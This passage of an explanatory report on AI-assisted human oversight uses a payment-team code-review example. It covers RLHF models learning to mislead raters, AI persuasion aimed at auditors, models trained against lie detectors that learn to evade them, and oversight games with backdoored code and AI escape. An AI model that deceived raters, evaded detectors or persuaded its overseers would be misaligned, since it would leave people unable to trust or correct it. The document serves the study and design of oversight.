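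A longer version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim and say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents. The critics also found that many of the programming problems had been truncated, but they would be somewhat surprised if that explained most of the effect on programs.

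The experiment is therefore poor evidence about how often ordinary training produces misleading models, though it is better evidence about what can happen when neither the model nor the rater has access to the facts. The corrected version is encouraging for assisted oversight because, once the reward model could read the story, giving correct answers was apparently the easier way to earn reward. This is a reason to give raters the evidence behind an answer during training as well as in review.

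*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a milder version of the problem. After training on feedback, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unsupported claims and true statements chosen to mislead. In a test of political neutrality, all four increased by about 4% to 10%. These figures measure misleading language and don't show that anyone believed it.

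An assistant trained on reviewers' reactions would have the same incentive. The payment team could instead reward it for comments that a test later confirms, but this wouldn't help with comments that no test can confirm or refute.

### Persuasion when a person decides

In assisted oversight, the result depends on what a person comes to believe. An assistant that can persuade people whether or not it is right can effectively make the decision itself, even though a person still gives the final approval.

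AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, people rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further.

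The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. In another experiment, the AI increased donations to a charity, relative to a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

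People were also bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned a lot from inaccurate claims just as often as from accurate ones.

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could use persuasion on the people who audit them. Their experiments don't test this. The researchers told the AI to persuade, and participants gave opinions on policy in a chat, where they had no equivalent of running a test order to check a claim. A payments engineer who can run one should be harder to persuade. Most of the persuasive effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but a reviewer who approves a change the same afternoon decides before that happens.

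The results suggest limiting how much an assistant can write. A reviewer can check three claims that cite line numbers but not 37 of them, and may take the large number as a sign that the assistant has been thorough. No one in these experiments was overseeing an AI, so we can only guess that a limit would help. Even the AI held to human speed was as persuasive as a champion debater who had trained against it.

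### Training against a lie detector

If people can't tell when a model is misleading them, developers might use a lie detector, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether its answer is deceptive. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, studied what happens when developers use a lie detector to help rate answers for training.

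Their method works like this:

1. Experts label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive, and researchers train the detector on them.
2. The detector scores a much larger set of answers and flags the suspicious ones.
3. Flagged answers go to an expensive rater who recognises lies. The rest go to a cheap rater who prefers a lie to the truth unless warned.
4. A reward model learns from these ratings, and the model trains against it.

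The researchers simulated both raters. In one example, a company's finance chief asks an AI whether anything unusual has happened with the company's app. The AI's instructions mention that the app recently recommended unsuitable content to children. The truthful answer describes the incident, and the deceptive one denies it.

An undetected lie earns 2 points, the truth earns 1 and a detected lie costs 1. If the detector catches a share *t* of lies, a model that lies without knowing which lies will pass earns on average

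2(1 − *t*) − *t* = 2 − 3*t*.

The average reward for lying is less than 1, the reward for honesty, whenever the detector catches more than a third of lies. But a model whose lies all go undetected receives 2 for each lie. A good detector therefore discourages careless lying but leaves an incentive to lie in ways it misses, as Cundy and Gleave acknowledge.

The training determines which of these incentives prevails. In some experiments, the trained model gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time and evaded the detector. It became honest if the detector caught enough lies, or if a strong enough penalty kept it close to its original behaviour. A training method that explored fewer new answers kept deception below 25% at realistic detection rates.

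*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the method gets worse as models grow. Larger models could be better at exploiting a detector's weaknesses, but their internal activity is also easier for a detector to read. The second effect was stronger. With a detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of answers that were undetected lies fell from 34% for a model with 1 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) to 14% for one with 405 billion.

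That is encouraging, but 14% is surprisingly high. If the detector had still been catching 99% of lies, undetected lies would have made up at most 1% of the model's answers, even if it lied in every one. So the trained model's lies must mostly have been different from those the researchers used to set the detector. Another AI judged which answers were lies, and its mistakes could account for part of the 14%, but probably not all of it, since that judge agreed with people 91% of the time in the earlier study.

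The detector also has to suit the task. A detector trained on the same kind of conversation wrongly flagged 0.3% of a Llama model's honest answers and 1.9% of a Qwen model's when it caught 90% of lies. Detectors trained on other data wrongly flagged between 3.7% and 14% for Llama and at least 43% for Qwen. At a rate of 43%, the expensive raters would spend much of their time on honest answers.

Hollinsworth and colleagues call their conversations somewhat contrived, because anyone who reads the instructions can see the lie. They also didn't test models that reason before answering. Even so, a detection rate measured before training is weak evidence about the trained model. A developer who trains a system using a detector or an assistant's ratings needs a separate way to find out what the system learned.

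### Who oversees the assistant

If the reviewer needs an assistant to judge the coding agent but can't be sure of the assistant, a second assistant could check the first. Something would then have to check the second, and adding more assistants doesn't end this regress unless the team has independent grounds for trusting at least one of them.

One candidate for a trusted assistant is a weaker model that people understand better. The team may have used an older model for a year and counted its failures, and a less capable model is probably less able to pursue hidden aims. However, it might miss subtle problems in the work it checks, even though it would notice obvious ones.

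Using a weaker model as the checker works if checking takes much less ability than doing the task. Otherwise, the weaker model is trustworthy but misses faults. Elasky and colleagues' debates helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Among Goel and colleagues' judges, the smaller models tended to be more influenced by similarity. The older model's record comes from reviewing older agents, whose mistakes may have been easier to find.

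The team could instead accept only output that it can check. This ends the regress because the last check is a test order, a multiplication or a proof checker, none of which depends on the assistant's aims. If an assistant tried to mislead the reviewer by claiming that a correct refund was a penny too high, a test order would show the right amount.

Under the rule, the team would have to ignore the assistant's opinion on whether a design is sensible or a research plan is promising, which is a serious loss. The rule also covers only the faults an assistant reports. An assistant with misaligned aims could report nine real faults and leave out the tenth, and every statement it made would pass the check. The team should probably adopt the rule wherever it can, but still assume that some faults go unreported.

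### Climbing in small steps

A more ambitious proposal is to build trust in steps. People check a model only slightly more capable than the ones they already trust. If it passes, it helps check the next, and so on until the chain reaches a system far too capable for people to check directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues calculated how likely such a chain is to succeed in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025).

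They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a usually stronger Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each player has an Elo rating, the measure of skill used in chess. The Guard's chance of winning is

P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*E*(Houdini) − *E*(Guard)) ÷ 400)).

If the Houdini's rating is 400 points higher than the Guard's, the Guard wins about 9% of games. These ratings measure skill at the particular game, and the researchers estimated how quickly skill in each role rises with a separate rating of general ability.

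In a chain of *n* steps, each Houdini's general ability exceeds its Guard's by only 1/*n* of the total gap. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each game easier for the Guard, but it also increases the number of games that Guards must win.

Take a gap of 400 points, and suppose that each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The formula then gives these chances of success:

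| Number of steps | Game favours neither side | Game favours the Guard by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 50% |
| 2 | 6% | 58% |
| 4 | 2% | 52% |

Increasing capability in small steps helps only when the overseer would have the advantage over an equally capable opponent. If neither side would have the advantage, dividing the increase into steps makes failure more likely. The proposal therefore depends on finding forms of oversight in which catching misbehaviour is easier than getting away with it.

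To find out which games are like this, Engels and colleagues had language models play four of them. They took general ability from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. For a gap of 400 points, they then calculated the chance of success with the best number of steps:

| Game | The Guard's job | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
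| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice that a program contains a hidden malicious function | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | 9.4% |

The overseer's chances fall further as the gap in ability widens. Debate had the highest success rate, but at 51.7% it was little better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. The effects of ability were more encouraging. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at fooling them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more from ability than Guards did, mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to spot.

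These percentages are not forecasts. Engels and colleagues measured only single games and calculated the results for whole chains by assuming that the trends continue. The models were instructed to act out misbehaviour, and all of them are now much less capable than the best models. The backdoors were often obvious to people, but only models played the games. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but models at every level of a chain might share the same blind spot.

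The study shows that anyone who proposes a chain has to provide a measured success rate for every step. Even when each step is likely to succeed, the chance that all of them succeed falls as steps are added. If each new generation of AI needs a new round of oversight, and each round has a 1% chance of failing permanently, the chance that oversight has never failed drops to half after 69 rounds. With a new generation every three months, that takes about 17 years. If each round has a 10% chance of failing, it takes about 20 months.

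### Overseers already in use

The researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 said that nobody has verified the alignment of the AI systems that oversee other AI systems, and they called this a core research gap. They added that the problem is growing because developers increasingly use AI in their own research, including for safety oversight.

The meeting's report says that developers now use their internal models throughout their organisations to build new models and automate safety evaluation. These are often a company's most capable models, and the company uses them before anyone outside can examine them. The report warns that this already makes it harder for companies to understand whether and how their safety oversight works.

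An internal overseer of this kind could have any of the problems in the interpreter example. It may be a close relative of the model it checks, so their errors may overlap heavily. Its developer may have trained it partly on the approval of the staff who read its reports. Tests with planted faults and tests for overlapping errors would reveal some of these problems, if the company runs them on the overseer as well as on the model it oversees. A company that doesn't know whether its overseers work can't estimate the success rate of even the first step of a chain.

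## What the human overseer must still be able to do

Using an AI assistant, even a trustworthy one, does not make someone an overseer. Suppose the payment team runs every code change through the strict AI filter described earlier, and a reviewer then approves everything that passes. The company's records show that a person approved each change, but the reviewer is supervising only if they would have stopped a faulty one.

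A human judgement counts as oversight if the person meets four conditions:

- Understanding: they know enough to tell acceptable work from unacceptable work, with whatever help they have.
- Attention: they examine the things the decision depends on.
- Time: they can finish examining them before the decision takes effect.
- Authority: their decision changes what happens.

A long run of approvals does not by itself prove that the reviewer fails these conditions, since every change might have been sound. But about one in 44 of the changes that passed that filter was faulty. At that rate, there is about a 99% chance that a reviewer who has approved 200 in a row, roughly a month's work, has let at least one fault through.

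The reason could lie in any of the four conditions. A reviewer who has never seen how the bank reports a failed payment will not realise that retrying one could pay a customer twice. Another reviewer may know this but, after the AI has passed 200 changes, read only the title of each one. If the company expects 40 approvals in five hours, each gets seven and a half minutes, compared with the hour and a half that the earlier calculation allowed for an assisted review. And if a manager merges rejected changes anyway to meet a deadline, the reviewer has no authority, however careful the review was. Reviewers can also have formal authority but little freedom to use it, for example if the company rewards them for the number of changes they approve.

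### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

A reviewer who meets all four conditions today may not meet them after a year of relying on an assistant. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made the classic argument for this, mostly about operators of industrial plants:

1. To supervise an automatic system and take over when it fails, a person needs skill and knowledge of the process.
2. People keep that skill and knowledge only by using them and seeing the results.
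3. Automation takes over the routine work that provided the practice.
4. It leaves people the abnormal situations, which demand more skill than usual.

So the more the system does, the less prepared its supervisor is when it goes wrong. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the time were "riding on" the skills of people who had once run plants by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills. The payment team may be in the same position if its senior engineers learned by writing payment code and its new engineers have only approved it.

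Operators also need to know what the process is doing now. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken at night by a fault in a change they approved without reading starts without that knowledge.

According to research that Bainbridge cites, even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers could likewise fill in a checklist without noticing what they are checking.

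Oversight is hardest when a company automates a decision because the machine makes it better than a person, and then asks a person to check the machine. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The person can judge only whether the decisions look broadly acceptable, unless designers make the computer work by methods and at a speed that people can follow, which may make it less efficient.

Assisted oversight partly avoids this problem, because a reviewer can confirm that a refund is a penny too high even if they couldn't have found the bug themselves. The argument also depends on supervision providing little practice. A plant operator watching steady dials gets almost none, but a code reviewer still gets practice if they predict a fault, run an order and see the result instead of just clicking approve.

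### Oversight that wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. Because the agent keeps asking for permission, people stop paying attention to what they approve. Developers take shortcuts, such as trusting that the agent will follow its plan or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. People who use agents from the start of their careers may never acquire the expertise to supervise them.

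Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that Bainbridge's plants did not have, because developers can train AI systems on their users' approvals. A tired reviewer approves a change quickly if the explanation is fluent. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the agent to produce similar changes and explanations. The agent's summaries become more confident and easier to skim, so the next reviewer examines them even less.

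In the earlier example of training on approval, a model raised its approval rate by five points by being right 60% of the time instead of 50%. Now suppose the raters are tired and approve 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. The same improvement in accuracy then raises the approval rate by only one point. If the model stays right 50% of the time but writes so fluently that tired raters approve 95% of its wrong answers too, its approval rate rises by five points. Training on the tired raters' approvals therefore rewards fluency much more than accuracy.

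The loop can arise without the developer intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility and do not measure it in a real system. It would be weaker where developers rely on tests or AI feedback instead of users' approvals, though AI feedback can bring the shared errors discussed earlier. Mitchell and colleagues propose guarding against the loop by checking approvals against independent measures of how well people are overseeing the AI.

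### Measured and reported losses

The evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite for these effects varies widely in strength. The best measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to help find growths in the bowel. When working without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards.

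That is a loss of about a fifth in a skill that matters to patients. But the study was observational, so changes in the patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the loss. It also measured how well doctors found growths without AI, and a doctor who finds fewer that way might still be good at judging the ones an AI points out.

*The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation* (Endsley and Kiris, 1995) reports an experiment on lost awareness in which people did a navigation task with an automated adviser that then failed. Poor awareness of the situation was associated with slower decisions after the failure. This shows that people can lose track of a task within one session, which is a different problem from losing the skill to do it.

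*Your brain on ChatGPT* (2025) found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model. We can infer little from this about whether they could judge someone else's essay.

Much of the evidence about coding agents is self-reported. Mitchell and colleagues cite a developer's blog post and an anonymous Reddit post as evidence that supervising these agents is tedious. They cite a doctor's essay about giving up an AI note-taker to support the claim that people hand over the thinking they need to understand a situation. These accounts show that some people find the work dull or feel less capable, but not that they catch fewer mistakes. Self-reports can also miss a loss of skill, since people don't always notice it.

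Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for people to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. The reply is reasonable, but researchers can measure how well people adapt. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers seem to have become better at judging sentences unaided during that research, so evaluating an AI's work can also build skill. None of these studies followed code reviewers through months of supervising agents, which is the evidence the payment team would most want.

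### How much understanding is enough

Oversight of a more capable system would be impossible by definition if the reviewer had to understand everything the agent does. In *Human-Centric AI Requires a Minimum Viable Level of Human Understanding*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) try to define a lower standard, the Cognitive Integrity Threshold, which is the least understanding of a task a person needs to oversee it meaningfully while an AI helps.

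The overseer must still be able to check an output (verification) and work out what went wrong, such as which assumption failed (reconstruction). They must also be able to recognise when the system is operating outside the conditions it can handle (boundary awareness).

A software developer can forget a programming language's syntax but must still be able to work out how the software could fail and what must always be true of it, for example that no customer gets the same refund twice. A doctor does not need to be able to diagnose patients without AI, but must be able to list plausible diagnoses, spot contradictions and recognise when to call for help.

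Lin and colleagues distinguish a lack of understanding from over-reliance and inattention. A vigilant reviewer may notice that refunds have doubled and still not know how to bring them down. Warnings and alarms will not help that reviewer. Greater reliability may not help either, because a system that rarely fails gives people few chances to learn how it fails.

They also argue that oversight tends to collapse suddenly once understanding drops below the threshold. On ordinary days, the AI makes up for what the person has forgotten, so nobody notices the loss until something unusual happens. This is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish that there is a sharp threshold or where it lies. Suppose diagnosing a payment failure takes five pieces of knowledge, and the reviewer has each with the same independent probability. If that probability is 95%, the reviewer has all five 77% of the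 time. At 80%, this falls to 33%, and at 60% to 8%. So a gradual loss of knowledge can cause a steep loss of ability without any threshold.

The payment team can use the idea without settling this question. It can give reviewers a past failure and a copy of the system, then see whether they can find the cause and limit the damage without the assistant.

### Supervising by results

Managers routinely supervise people whose work they could not do. A hospital director who cannot perform surgery can still notice that one surgeon's patients keep returning with infections. On this view, the payment company does not need anyone who understands the agent's code. It can compare refunds with orders every night, track complaints, and restrict or replace the agent if the figures get worse.

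This is a serious alternative, and most organisations depend on some version of it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach called systemic oversight, in which people look at a system's behaviour over many tasks, often over days or weeks, and then retrain it, redesign it or change how the organisation uses it. Aggregate figures can also reveal problems that no single case shows, such as a system treating one group of customers worse than another.

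Supervising work by its results is effective when bad results appear quickly, are easy to recognise and do limited damage. It is much less effective against rare disasters. If each software release had a 3% chance of exposing customers' card numbers, a company would still have about a one in twenty chance of getting through 100 releases without an incident. At ten releases per working day, that would take two weeks, and the company could then expect an exposure every three or four working days on average. For a research plan or an assessment of whether an AI is scheming, the result may arrive too late or never.

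Managers also rely on other people to help them interpret results. The hospital director can ask another surgeon to examine the infections, and nurses can complain. If AI agents did all the surgery and reviewing, the director would have the same figures but nobody independent to explain them. Someone also has to know which results to measure, since an agent could reduce the number of complaints by making the complaint form harder to find. Supervising by results therefore means fewer people need detailed understanding, but the company still needs some who have it.

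### Whose instruction prevails

Understanding is of little use if nobody knows whose decision counts. *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, reconstructs what happened when a passenger jet and a cargo jet approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002.

Both aircraft carried TCAS, an automatic system that warns crews of a possible collision. The two units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. The air traffic controller noticed the danger late and told the passenger jet to descend. Seven seconds later, the passenger jet's crew got a TCAS instruction to climb, and the cargo crew got one to descend.

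The passenger jet's copilot objected that TCAS, the collision-avoidance system, had commanded a climb. The commander replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The cargo jet's crew followed TCAS and descended too. The aircraft collided 36 seconds after the conflicting instruction. The official German accident report, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), records 71 deaths.

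The controller was working alone and moving between two screens ten feet apart. Maintenance had disabled a visual collision alert and the main telephone system. But investigators also found that each crew had acted as its airline had trained it. The passenger jet's manual put the controller's instructions first, and the cargo airline's put TCAS first.

The crews needed a common rule for whether to obey TCAS or the controller, because with 36 seconds left they couldn't compare instructions and agree on a response. If both had obeyed TCAS, one plane would have climbed while the other descended. If both had obeyed only the controller, the cargo jet would have stayed level while the other plane descended, and they might also have missed each other, though the controller had acted too late to guarantee normal separation.

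After the Überlingen collision, investigators recommended that pilots follow TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, when it conflicts with a controller, because it issues instructions to climb or descend only when other ways of keeping aircraft apart have failed or are about to. Seventeen months before the collision, the crew of a Japanese airliner had followed a controller's instruction to descend while TCAS instructed them to climb, and nine people were seriously hurt when the plane dodged another aircraft. According to the FAA, Japanese investigators issued their recommendation to always obey TCAS a few weeks after Überlingen.

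Having authority over a system can therefore include deciding in advance to follow its instructions in certain situations. The TCAS case doesn't show that people should usually defer to machines, because TCAS has one narrow job and coordinates both aircraft, and the controller did not know what instructions it had given the crews.

Code review rarely has to be settled in seconds, unlike decisions about an aircraft in flight. The payment team could let either the reviewer or the AI block a merge until someone resolves the disagreement. It needs a different rule for emergencies, when the software is already overpaying customers and waiting costs money. The team should name who decides and make sure that person can see advice from both the AI and the engineers.

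### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. The payment team's coding agent is probably not one of them. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the current text of the requirement, obliges providers to design high-risk systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

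The system must reach its users in a form that enables overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

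These duties cover understanding and authority well but attention only partly, because a person can be aware of automation bias and still give in to it. The warnings in Jain and colleagues' displays did not prevent over-reliance. Article 14 does not specify how long an overseer should have for each decision, although a company could hardly claim that oversight was effective if people had no time for it. It also does not require an AI assistant, though the interface tools could include one.

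No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law that amended the Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that delays in preparing technical standards and national frameworks made compliance harder than expected.

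*Keeping an Eye on AI* sets a more demanding standard than Article 14, which lists what a system must enable people to do. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A company could give the reviewer who approves everything a clear display, a training course and a stop button. These might largely satisfy Article 14, but if the reviewer never stops a faulty change, the oversight is ineffective by the paper's standard.

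Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. They then ask whether overseers can intervene and whether a workable intervention exists. These questions cover the four conditions and add two useful points. Even an attentive expert cannot check the logs for a fault if the system kept none, and someone who has the power to intervene may be unwilling to use it.

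They also look at how organisations divide up the work. When they applied their framework to hiring, they found a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave responsibility to the other. Article 14 requires two people to confirm some biometric identifications separately, and keeping the confirmations separate may reduce that risk.

The framework's standard is harder to apply, because measuring prevented harm means estimating what would have happened without the overseer. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that testing oversight against legal requirements is also difficult. They tried their framework on four kinds of work and found it useful for planning, but this does not show that organisations using it have fewer accidents.

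### Keeping the ability to oversee

Bainbridge's remedy was for operators to practise by controlling the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or by using a simulator if that was impractical. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge wanted them to teach general strategies for solving problems. On the payment team, each reviewer could regularly read a critical change without the assistant and then compare their findings with its analysis.

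The colonoscopy study suggests that some practice without AI may not be enough to maintain skill. The doctors still did some examinations without AI, and they found fewer growths in those examinations. If AI caused the decline, that amount of unaided work did not prevent it. More practice, or practice with better feedback, might have prevented it, but the study did not test either.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, have a longer record. Airport security systems insert images of fictional threats into X-rays of bags, and researchers have studied how well the results measure a screener's performance. The method is better at revealing a sudden lapse than at measuring small differences. A reviewer who normally catches 80% of planted errors has less than a 1% chance of missing three in a row, so three consecutive misses are a good reason for a break. But a reviewer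 who catches four out of ten could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

Bainbridge warned against making an automatic system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. The payment team can reduce this problem by telling reviewers that some faults are planted, and it must remove those faults before release. It could also watch for reviews that get shorter while approvals stay constant. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is workplace surveillance, and a reviewer who knows about it can leave a change open on the screen longer.

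Experimental evidence supports rotating people between supervising a task and doing it, at least over short periods. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996), people flew a simulator while an automatic system monitored the engines. They noticed few of the system's failures in the first 40 minutes, but significantly more after monitoring the engines themselves for ten minutes. This suggests that rotation can restore attention, though watching engine gauges is a much simpler task than reviewing code.

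Pauses can mean rest breaks or delays built into a decision. Helton and Russell (2015), in *Rest is best*, found that rest helped people recover their ability to watch for signals. Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second wait was one of the designs that reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, though some over-reliance remained. Both experiments tested immediate performance, so neither shows whether pauses preserve skill over months.

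All of these remedies take some of the time the assistant saves. In the earlier calculation, three reviewers with 25 reading hours a week each could just keep up with the agents. If each spent two and a half of those hours working unaided on practice cases, the team would need a fourth reviewer, which is still far fewer than the twenty it would need with no assistant.
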